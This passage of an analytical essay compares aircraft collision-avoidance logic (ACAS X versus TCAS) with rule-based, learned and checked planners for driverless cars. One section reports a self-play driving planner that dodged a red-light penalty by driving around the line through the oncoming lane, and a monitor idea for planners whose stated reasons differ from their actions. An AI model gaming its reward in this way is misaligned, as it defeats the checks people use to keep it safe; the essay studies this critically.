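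ACAS X also alerted less often. This matters because more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the US recordings came during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were passing with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that gap, TCAS always alerts and the tuned ACAS X does not. The size of the overall reduction is uncertain, because Holland and colleagues give it as 59% in their abstract and summary table but 50% in the text of their results, without explaining the difference. The 59% reduction in collision risk is a separate figure, which does follow from the two risk ratios. Castle's slides, which cover a set of encounters that includes military and formation flights, show versions of the ACAS X logic with 15% to 39% fewer alerts than TCAS.

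Even the lowest of these figures supports the main argument for optimisation. If the TCAS rules had achieved the best possible balance between collisions and alerts, no new logic using the same sensors could have improved on both. The new logic did improve on both, although the TCAS rules had been refined for decades.

Every round of tuning produced a lower risk ratio than TCAS, but the first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. A crew would have heard repeated contradictory orders. The versions from the first three rounds also issued fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive ones, which tell a pilot to climb or descend.

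In each case the computer had minimised the cost it was given, but that cost left out much of what pilots care about. Holland and colleagues raised the general cost of alerts and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. They also raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second reversal infinite, which is in effect a rule against it, since no reduction in other costs can outweigh it. By the ninth round, disruptive alerts were 28% below the TCAS level and reversals were about two-thirds below it. Strengthened advisories rose by 6%, because the new logic tends to start with a mild instruction and strengthen it only if necessary.

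These corrections took fifteen months, covering only the tuning of a prototype, while TCAS 7.1 took six years including validation, so comparing the two somewhat overstates the advantage of ACAS X. Still, changing a cost and recomputing the table is far simpler than finding every rule that a new rule might disturb. According to Castle's slides, computing a table takes about five minutes and simulating the result about twenty. Deciding what to ask for was the slow part, and people found some of the worst behaviour by inspecting hundreds of individual encounters, because the overall risk ratio did not reveal it.

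### Tuned to its own test

An optimiser can exploit any gap between the model and the real world, and the tests may have the same gap. Stroeve's main criticism of ACAS X concerns how engineers have usually allowed for faulty altitude readings. They simulate an encounter with perfect instruments, then adjust the final distance between the aircraft for altimeter error. But in a real encounter, a wrong reading can change the advisory itself, which may change the rest of the encounter.

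In one of Stroeve's simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are both descending, and only one pilot follows the system's instructions. With perfect sensors, that pilot is instructed first to maintain the descent and then to climb, and the aircraft miss each other by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, the second instruction can be to descend faster, and the aircraft nearly collide.

Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters that would end in a near-collision if nobody acted, and included altimeter errors in the simulations from the start. The table shows how much higher the estimated probability of a near-collision was than with the usual method.

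| Type of encounter | Rise for TCAS II | Rise for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes in vertical speed | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa did worse here because its designers had tuned it in simulations that used the same shortcut. The results fit that explanation but do not prove it. The 63% rise was also from a low base, and ACAS Xa still had considerably lower risk than TCAS II in encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed when the sensors were perfect and the pilots responded normally. Pilots' responses generally mattered more than sensor errors or the choice of system. The finding is a good reason for regulators to test optimised logic on models that its designers did not use for tuning, but it does not show that the old rules were safer.

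A second problem affects ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Besides last-moment advisories, it gives remote pilots earlier guidance on how to stay well clear of other traffic. Stroeve simulated two drones of equal speed converging at 45 degrees, with one remote pilot following the guidance strictly. That pilot's drone turns away, heads back towards its course once the guidance allows, meets the same conflict and turns away again, so it never gets past the other aircraft. When both pilots follow the guidance, the drones can push each other ever farther from their destinations. Computer scientists call this livelock, a situation in which each process keeps reacting to the other and neither finishes.

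Optimised logic can evidently leave a vehicle stuck, just as written rules can. The drones in these examples do not collide, and giving one of them a higher speed can be enough to let it pass. The problem also arises partly because the simulated pilots turn back towards their course as soon as they are allowed to. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, recommend studying whether the guidance should also cover the return to course.

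### The missing reward function

One attraction of a stated cost is that people can argue about it directly. A pilots' union could say that a hundred alerts for one near-collision is too many, and passengers might reply that it is too few. But neither could look up the figure actually used in the published standards for ACAS Xa and Xu. Stroeve notes that the standards list the algorithms, 362 for Xa and 582 for Xu, but omit the decision model and the reward function from which the computer produced the tables. RTCA, the US body that publishes standards for aircraft electronics, distributes the tables as data files of 80 megabytes for Xa and 5 gigabytes for Xu.

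An avionics manufacturer can therefore build the system, and somebody with the tables can find out what it would advise in any state, but the tables don't show why. An engineer could only try to infer the costs by experiment, as with a learned planner. In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that engineers might not be able to understand the optimised logic directly and would need confidence in the method that generated it. Outsiders need the model and the costs to gain that confidence. The designers already have both and could publish them, which would take much less work than retraining a neural network.

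### Permitted but not required

Regulators have moved slowly. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but no manufacturer had applied for certification by September 2023, according to Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*. The FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II version 7.1, but it does not require anyone to switch and excludes unmanned aircraft. Draft text from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes ACAS Xa as equivalent to the older logic, although the 2013 simulations might support a stronger claim.

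Pressure for wider use of ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and fitting it to existing ones that must now carry TCAS. A bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, would only set up a committee to consider which aircraft should carry ACAS Xa. It is unclear how many airliners already use the system. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS X as having arrived in US airspace but gives no figures.

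The Potomac crash also shows the limits of a better table. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress resolution advisories at low altitude, so neither would have told the airliner's crew to climb or descend, according to an FAA official's testimony reported in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. People set those cut-offs by hand, and the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a provision that would require the FAA to study whether to lower them. The NTSB (2026) found that, in simulation, fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a developmental version for helicopters, cut the risk of a near-collision by more than half without changing the airliner's cut-offs.

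### Five variables and a street

The table works because a few numbers are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft. Five variables with 25 values each give about 9.8 million states, and seven give 6.1 billion. The designers of ACAS Xu wanted advice on both turning and climbing but considered the combined problem too large to solve. They computed the horizontal and vertical logic separately, so the result is not optimal for movement in three dimensions. Other researchers have replaced large tables with compact neural networks, which then need their own verification.

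The street with the double-parked van has a cyclist, an oncoming driver and perhaps a pedestrian about to step out from behind the van, each with a position, a speed and intentions. A finer model could store some of this. Planners that compute costs only for the immediately available paths avoid the giant table, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. For aircraft, engineers could start from radar tracks and a pilot trained to respond in a standard way. For the cyclist, they would have to estimate how likely he is to wobble, brake or swing wide when a van door opens, and how that changes when a car is close behind him.

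## The case for learning decisions from data

Developers of learned planners think no team can estimate such probabilities for every kind of road user or write a rule for every situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem, in which rare situations are effectively endless and engineers can spend years adding rules for cases that human drivers handle by intuition. A planner trained on enough driving is supposed to learn patterns that also hold in situations nobody anticipated.

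Balajee Kannan of Motional, a driverless-car developer owned by Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv, gave Tech Brew the example of a car that has to turn left at a light where traffic has backed up. A rule-based planner keeps trying to change lanes at the same spot and gets stuck if other cars fill the gap. A learned planner can learn to follow the cars ahead when they start to move over early. An engineer could write a rule for this queue too, but *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025), Motional's own account of the change, argues that rules conflict and interact in unforeseen ways as they accumulate. Engineers had the same trouble with the rules in TCAS.

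Hu also objects to dividing a driving system into stages, because each stage passes on only the information that engineers selected. The planner might receive the cyclist's position and speed, for example, but not the glance over his shoulder that shows he is about to pull out.

Vijay Badrinarayanan of Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, makes a related argument in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). He says pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, while human drivers stay safe by being cautious when they don't know what comes next. This describes well how a planner should behave, but it doesn't show that training produces that behaviour.

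Some experimental evidence suggests that varied training helps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares planners that practised in simulation on different numbers of maps. The rate of at-fault collisions in tests was 42.8% with 10 maps, 28.9% with 100, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. The gain had levelled off by 50,000 maps, when the rate was 3.8%.

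### What the companies have replaced

Tesla made the most complete change. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network that runs from camera images to the car's controls. Version 14 is about 30 times larger and also uses microphones to help detect sirens. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 to early testers. According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), navigation now uses a model trained on the routes Tesla drivers prefer, at first only for the start and end of a trip. Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and applies the same figure to the rate of critical interventions, which measures takeovers, not crashes.

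Some of the new behaviour still looks like an ordinary written rule. For example, the car can slow down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels this twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there.

Tesla's customers use a supervised version, but the company also runs a driverless taxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025 with safety drivers on board. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Tesla had removed safety monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, now carries public passengers in Austin and Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

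These taxis operate only in zones covering parts of cities, mainly on low-speed routes. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) reports that customers' cars may also drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the same zones. Tesla's learned planner may well cope with roads that nobody prepared it for, but the company does not yet rely on this ability without a human driver.

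Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, was researching end-to-end learning when it was still an obscure subject, and he co-founded the company in 2017. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them or writing code for local quirks. Its main products, robotaxis built by Stellantis for Uber's network and a Nissan van due in Japan by March 2028, have not yet launched. Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that Wayve's system was the most advanced but that it was difficult to see how it made decisions.

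Motional announced in February 2025 that it was replacing its rule-based planner. In the new design, a network trained to predict traffic also proposes a limited set of paths, and a conventional optimiser adds more. A second trained model ranks all the paths for safety, comfort and resemblance to human driving. Somebody must still decide how much each of those three counts, which is also one of the main choices in writing a cost function. Motional was not carrying paying passengers in early 2025 because it had paused its commercial service to develop the technology.

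The change extends well beyond these three companies. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that Rivian plans a supervised end-to-end system for 2026, as do NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz together. Momenta, a Chinese supplier, claims 26 carmakers as partners, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan. Waymo also uses end-to-end learning but keeps written rules alongside it.

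Part of the attraction is commercial. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy than traditional systems, but he would not call either technology safer.

### Small mistakes that grow

Most learned planners are first trained to imitate human drivers. Training looks for the policy π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all recorded scenes, where s is a scene, a is what the human driver did in it, and ℓ measures how far the policy's choice is from the driver's. The average includes only scenes that human drivers encountered, but once the planner is driving, its own mistakes can take it into scenes outside that set.

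If a car trained on recordings of drivers drifts to within half a metre of a cyclist, and none of those drivers ever came that close, no recording shows how to move away again. The car's next action may be worse than the last and take it into a situation even less like those in the recordings.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result:

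J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

- J(π) is the expected total cost when the learned policy makes T decisions in a row, each with a cost between 0 and 1.
- J(π*) is the same total for the expert whom the policy imitates.
- ε is the probability that the policy chooses differently from the expert, measured in scenes that the expert would reach.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally where the T² term comes from. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, all T − t + 1 steps from t onward go wrong. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2 expected mistakes when mistakes are rare.

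The following calculations assume a car that makes ten decisions a second and has a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected bad steps if the car recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

In the worst case, doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of bad steps for a car that recovers, but nearly quadruples it for one that does not. A car ten centimetres off its usual line will normally still see a familiar street and steer back. But the result explains why a planner can match human drivers almost perfectly on recordings and still drive badly.

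The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect examples of recovery. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the scenes it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data include the scene half a metre from the cyclist and how to recover from it. The extra cost is then on the order of uTε, where ε is now the error rate in scenes the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

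But some mistakes can't be corrected. If the car has pulled out directly in front of a lorry, even the best driver may not be able to prevent a crash, and u can be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no method that consults an expert can improve on plain imitation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where mistakes are harmless. On a public road, a partly trained planner's mistakes could injure a cyclist. Tesla instead used the moments when human drivers took over as a training signal for version 12, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Motional simulates several steps in a row, so that training exposes the planner to the results of its own errors. Hu says that doing this naively takes more than ten times as much computing, and that Motional has since reduced the computing needed by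 a factor of more than eight.

None of this adds a term for harm to the formula. Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that imitation tends to reproduce human biases along with human skill, and they describe a first phase of training that uses a curated set of good driving. Choosing what counts as good driving is one of the few ways to make an imitating planner more careful. An engineer who discards every recording of a driver passing within a metre of a cyclist has in effect set a minimum distance, but that distance isn't written anywhere in the finished planner, and the planner may not keep to it.

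### 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

Reinforcement learning can teach a system to drive without copying human drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a planner entirely in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where the same neural network controlled every moving car, cyclist and pedestrian. Computers have mastered chess and Go by this method, called self-play. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

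Up to 150 road users share each simulated map. They can see the sizes, positions and speeds of others nearby but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the network picks one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration for each road user. The training program then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less.

The reward is a sum of the terms below, where α is a weight that the simulator draws at random for each road user.

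| Term | What changes the score | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s), α from 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | −α, α from 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Accelerating too hard or too abruptly | −α for each limit exceeded, α from 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Pointing along the lane or against it | Small credit or larger penalty |
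| Lane position | Keeping to a preferred line within the lane | Small credit or penalty |
| Velocity | Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 a second at most |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | −0.0075 a second at most |
| Stop line | Crossing it at a red light | −α, α from 0 to 1 |
| Time | Each second spent moving | −0.000025 |

Because the weights vary, some simulated drivers are careful, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. None can see the others' weights, so each has to learn to cope with every kind of driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at arbitrary moments. The finished planner beat earlier ones on three driving benchmarks, although its training included no human driving.

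### What the reward leaves out

A planner trained this way has learned to avoid collisions because someone assigned them a numerical penalty. That penalty is a crude measure of harm. With the collision weight at its maximum of 3, the penalty is 4 points for hitting something at 10 metres a second and 5 points at 20, although the car's kinetic energy quadruples. Hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as hitting a parked van at the same speed. The simulator could not easily support a better measure, because it detects when two outlines touch but does not simulate the crash that follows.

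In ordinary driving this probably matters little, since a planner trained with almost any large collision penalty learns to avoid the collisions it can. It matters when the planner must trade a chance of hitting the van against a chance of hitting the cyclist, because nothing in the reward makes the cyclist count for more.

Rewards can also have unintended side effects. Like most methods of this kind, GIGAFLOW discounts future rewards, so a reward one step later is worth 0.999 times as much. Suppose a car could collect four rewards of 1 just beyond a red light. Waiting 10 seconds, or about 33 steps, would reduce their total value by 0.13. Waiting two minutes would reduce it by 1.3, which is more than the largest possible penalty for running the light, so a planner that maximised its reward would run the light rather than wait that long.

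Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this impatience by limiting red lights in the simulator to 10 seconds. They report that the finished planner also waits at longer ones. So it waits at long red lights partly because its training included none, which is hard to guess from reading the reward.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller planners in a similar way on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them on real roads. In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. Their planner sometimes avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because their definition of a violation differed from the test's. The original GIGAFLOW planner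 ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was much the same, so they do not fully understand why their planner ran more.

The researchers had also given no reward for giving way at stop lines, which on their map mostly stand for yield signs. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the planner changed its behaviour in only one of the 63 meetings, so it had learned to avoid collisions without learning which car had right of way.

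The results with pedestrians were similar. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the planner stopped before the crossing in 14% of tests, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in the other 15%. A pedestrian would want the car to stop, but the reward counted only collisions. Sisask and colleagues say that their planners still crash and leave the road too often for real use.

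They suggest longer training, larger models and more reward terms, such as a penalty for passing someone who is waiting to cross. But a reward can only include what a program can compute, and they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line. An engineer who wanted to avoid writing a rule for giving way therefore still needs one to score the planner.

Recordings of human driving can fill some of these gaps. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that driving systems trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people, so it uses a model of human driving to reward them for behaving more like humans. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding 30 minutes of human driving to training on 100 maps cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to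 21.8%. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that commercial developers usually train their systems by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning.

### Planners that give reasons

Some newer models describe the situation in writing before they choose a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the best-known example. On the street with the double-parked van, such a model might write that the cyclist has moved out to pass the van and will soon move back in, so the car should wait.

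Matt Cragun of NVIDIA said at the summit in Japan that models that learn by imitation handle common patterns well but have trouble with cases missing from their training. He said Alpamayo is meant to reason through an unfamiliar scene step by step and correct its path in real time. The idea is plausible, since a scene that appears in no recording may still consist of familiar parts. For example, a planner that has never seen a mattress fall off a van beside a cyclist may have seen falling objects and cyclists who swerve. But Cragun was describing his own company's product, and his account does not show how often the reasoning leads to a better path.

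Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and is too big for a car's computer. NVIDIA therefore uses distillation, in which a smaller model, with about 2 billion parameters, learns to reproduce what the large one does. Distillation is also a form of imitation, with the large model in place of the human driver. The large model is needed for rare scenes, but the small one may not copy it well in those scenes, so developers need to test the version that goes into the car.

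Turing, a Japanese company, wants its planner to drive like a cautious person who thinks somebody might be about to step out. It trains the planner to infer what could be hidden in the camera's blind spots, and uses language as an intermediate step.

A planner that works in words can mention harm, while one that only imitates paths cannot. But a sentence about a cyclist who might fall will slow the car only if training has linked such sentences to slowing down. The reason the planner states may also differ from the real reason for its decision.

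### Too few crashes to learn from

Sceptics object that serious crashes are too rare for a planner to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a rate of one fatal crash per million hours for human drivers. NVIDIA's open dataset has about 1,700 hours of driving, so at that rate a developer would need nearly 600 datasets of the same size to expect one fatal crash. A fleet of millions of cars will record many crashes, but a planner that learns by imitation cannot use them directly, because it would learn to repeat the actions that ended in a crash.

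Developers reply that they don't train on a random sample. Motional searches its recordings for difficult moments, such as aggressive cut-ins, turns across traffic and encounters with cyclists. Rivian's cars upload only events the company considers important or interesting. These recordings include many near misses, which show how drivers avoided a collision.

In simulation, a planner can crash as often as training requires. Most simulated driving soon becomes routine, so GIGAFLOW's training program discards the roughly 80% of steps that went almost exactly as expected and learns from the more informative ones.

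This answers the objection about numbers, but the planner learns to avoid crashes with simulated people. In GIGAFLOW, a cyclist is a small vehicle controlled by the same network as the cars and trained with the same kinds of reward. These simulated cyclists never fall off or swerve because a van door opens. Sisask and colleagues also gave their planners a perfect view of nearby traffic, and they say that training for real streets will have to include sensor errors and people hidden behind walls.

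## The case for a learned planner with a separate check

Engineers can't predict what a learned planner will do on every street, but they can limit which of its decisions the car carries out. In a checked planner, the learned part proposes a path, and a separate component accepts it, rejects it or substitutes a fallback. Even if the planner is large and opaque, the check can be much smaller, perhaps only a few safe distances of the kind RSS defines, and therefore much easier to verify.

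*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the basic rule as a formula:

u = u_nom if u_nom is in U_adm, and u = u_safe otherwise

- u_nom is the command that the planner proposes.
- U_adm is the set of commands that pass the check.
- u_safe is the fallback.
- u is the command that the vehicle carries out.

The hard part of the formula is defining U_adm, the set of allowed commands, and u_safe, the fallback command. In this framework, a command is allowed only if the software predicts that the vehicle will stay safe and still be able to finish its trip. The fallback is to stay in the lane and slow down.

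A check can also look at something other than the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists monitors that flag scenes unlike the training data. For planners that give written reasons, it proposes a monitor that compares the path with the planner's description of what it is about to do. This monitor would catch a planner that writes "wait for the cyclist" and then pulls out, but it would pass one that writes "squeeze past the cyclist" and does so.

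### What the companies say they have built

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, makes the best-known case for this design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent validation layer on board the car that checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not say in this passage how often the layer intervenes or what the car does instead.

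Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. He may be right, and Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies. But as Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour Waymo, because it has the longest head start.

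General Motors (GM) calls its version "compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a learned system that generates paths and guardrails that directly make those paths obey physics, stay within drivable space and keep safety margins. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at GM, thinks that only putting constraints around an end-to-end model makes it safer but no easier to inspect or validate. GM's design therefore also produces maps and tracks of nearby objects that engineers can read. Agarwal presents the design as a solution for 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rest to other research.

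NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning system and an end-to-end system that uses Alpamayo. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), both generate paths, and an "arbitration layer" evaluates them and picks one in real time. The classical system can therefore supply a path as well as veto the other system's. NVIDIA acknowledges that the first car to use the software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, is a supervised Level 2 product, so a human driver provides a further check.

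At the same event in Japan, a PwC consultant described combining written safety constraints with end-to-end judgement as the mainstream approach to development. But all three companies are describing their own products, and Waymo's crash record covers the whole system, so it cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of published research, expects practical systems to need checks of this kind, but finds that the public evidence is still mostly benchmark results.

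### Two planners and a two-second check

An academic system called Mosaic is easier to examine. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, built it at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and measured what each part contributed. At every time step it works as follows:

1. Two planners each propose a path. One is the rule-based Predictive Driver Model, which generates 15 candidates from five speeds and three positions in the lane and submits the best. The other is FlowDrive, a neural network that learned from recorded driving, in a version with some extra processing of its output.
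2. A verifier forecasts where everyone else will be, assuming that they all keep their current speed and direction. It rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds.
3. A cost function ranks the paths that are left.
4. If neither path passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

The cost function gives each path a score, and the highest score has the lowest cost:

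score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies them, so a path that scores zero for leaving the road or driving too far against traffic scores zero overall. The progress gate lowers the score of paths that barely move. Performance is a weighted average of the time to a predicted collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2).

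For every path the check rejects, engineers can see which planner proposed it and why the car didn't follow it. They still can't see why the network proposed a bad path.

### Where the improvement came from

Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic in 1,118 simulated scenarios based on real drives. Each of its two planners caused 25 at-fault collisions when used alone, and the full system caused 16. Their ablation, in which they removed parts of the system and repeated the test, suggests that this improvement did not come simply from having two planners.

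| Planner | Check | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Driver Model | Its original check | 25 |
| FlowDrive | Its original check | 25 |
| Both | None | 40 |
| Predictive Driver Model | Mosaic's check | 17 |
| FlowDrive | Mosaic's check | 15 |
| Both (full Mosaic) | Mosaic's check | 16 |

With Mosaic's check in place, either planner alone did about as well as both together, and Le Large and colleagues treat the differences between 15, 16 and 17 as noise. The improvement came from a stricter check and harder braking. The planners' original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at about 4 metres per second squared, while Mosaic's works at every speed and brakes twice as hard.

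The second planner helps the car keep moving. At least one planner failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so when one failed, the car could usually take the other's path instead of braking. The car scores zero in a scenario after a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision. This happened in 17 scenarios with both planners, compared with 23 and 28 for the single planners under the same check.

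The researchers inspected all 16 remaining collisions. They blamed ten on the benchmark, which sometimes starts the car where a crash is unavoidable or replays objects that were never there, and two on the method of assigning fault. If no planner could have avoided those ten, they were presumably among the original 25 too, so avoidable collisions fell from about 15 to 6. The last four came from sensor noise and the assumption that everyone keeps a constant speed. A better cost function would not have prevented those four, because the check relied on a wrong forecast.

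### The cyclist under Mosaic's rules

In the example of the double-parked van, the oncoming car is 130 metres away and passing takes six seconds. The Predictive Driver Model can't change lanes, so it proposes to wait. Suppose FlowDrive proposes to pass wide.

In two seconds the cars will still be 90 metres apart, so both paths pass the check. The overtaking path would pass even a six-second check, because at constant speeds the car gets back into its lane with 10 metres to spare. The engineer's written rule rejected the same manoeuvre because it required a 40-metre margin, whereas Mosaic's verifier requires none.

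The choice therefore depends on the cost function. If waiting earns half marks for progress and full marks for everything else, it scores (5 × 0.5 + 7 + 2) / 14, or 0.82. Passing may earn full marks for performance, but the formula multiplies that by a direction score of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against traffic. The whole manoeuvre covers about 60 metres, so the penalty probably applies and passing scores 0.5 at best. The car therefore waits, but Mosaic's cautious choice has little to do with the danger from the oncoming car. It would make the same choice if that car were 400 metres away, because a gap that large doesn't affect the score.

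The system also does not measure harm. A path that misses the cyclist by 20 centimetres passes the check, and no term in the score rewards leaving him more room. The collision term depends on how much of the car's outline overlaps the other road user's. If the car covers 9 square metres and the bicycle 1, a path that runs over the bicycle loses only a ninth of its collision score, while one that fully overlaps another car loses all of it. The verifier rejects such a path once the collision is within two seconds, but anyone who wants the check to protect cyclists in particular would have to add that.

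### When both parts miss the same cyclist

The argument for a separate check depends on the check and the planner failing at different times. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions and the check misses one dangerous path in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions. If both parts rely on the same camera software and fail because it missed a cyclist, a dangerous path could get through as often as once in 10,000 decisions, in which case the check adds nothing.

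By that standard, "independent" seems to overstate how separate Waymo's layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes the layer as separate, but says that one foundation model produces both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The layer may have other inputs, and some sharing is hard to avoid in a car with one set of sensors. GM's guardrails can likewise use object tracks from the same learned encoders that feed the planner. As described, NVIDIA's design looks the most independent. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani says the classical system provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, though he runs the company's automotive business and gives no failure rates.

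*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that relies on the planner's own forecasts. The researchers left an existing learned planner unchanged, generated improved versions of its paths, and screened those for collisions with other road users at the positions the planner predicted. On 220 simulated routes, collision events fell only from 117 to 97. The drop may have been small partly because the car stalled less and completed more of each route, which gave it more chances to crash. But the researchers also say that any check based on a planner's predictions inherits the limitations of those predictions.

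The check tested each path only against the most likely movement of every other road user. Testing against every movement with a probability of at least 10% raised the share of situations with no acceptable path from 11.2% to 22.6%, so the researchers kept the looser version. A check that allows for everything other road users might do will often leave the car with no acceptable path.

### Braking as a last resort

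Mosaic's emergency stop does not have to pass the check. Some final option is necessary, and a simple, predictable one is sensible, but it isn't always safe. From 10 metres a second, the car stops in about 6 metres. A driver behind at the same speed, who takes a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs more than 18 metres to stop, so he will hit the car if he is following less than 12 metres back. That driver would usually be at fault, so a check for collisions that are the car's fault would probably not count the crash.

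Braking can be worse halfway through overtaking. Suppose the car is beside the cyclist when the oncoming driver speeds up to 15 metres a second, and neither planner finds a way back into the car's lane. The check triggers braking when the cars are 50 metres apart. The car then stops in the wrong lane about 25 metres from the other driver, who must brake hard almost at once.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a step before braking as a last resort. If the ordinary paths fail, the software looks for a recovery manoeuvre, which may have several stages, and verifies it before starting. If it finds none, it still brakes, and the paper acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a verified path.

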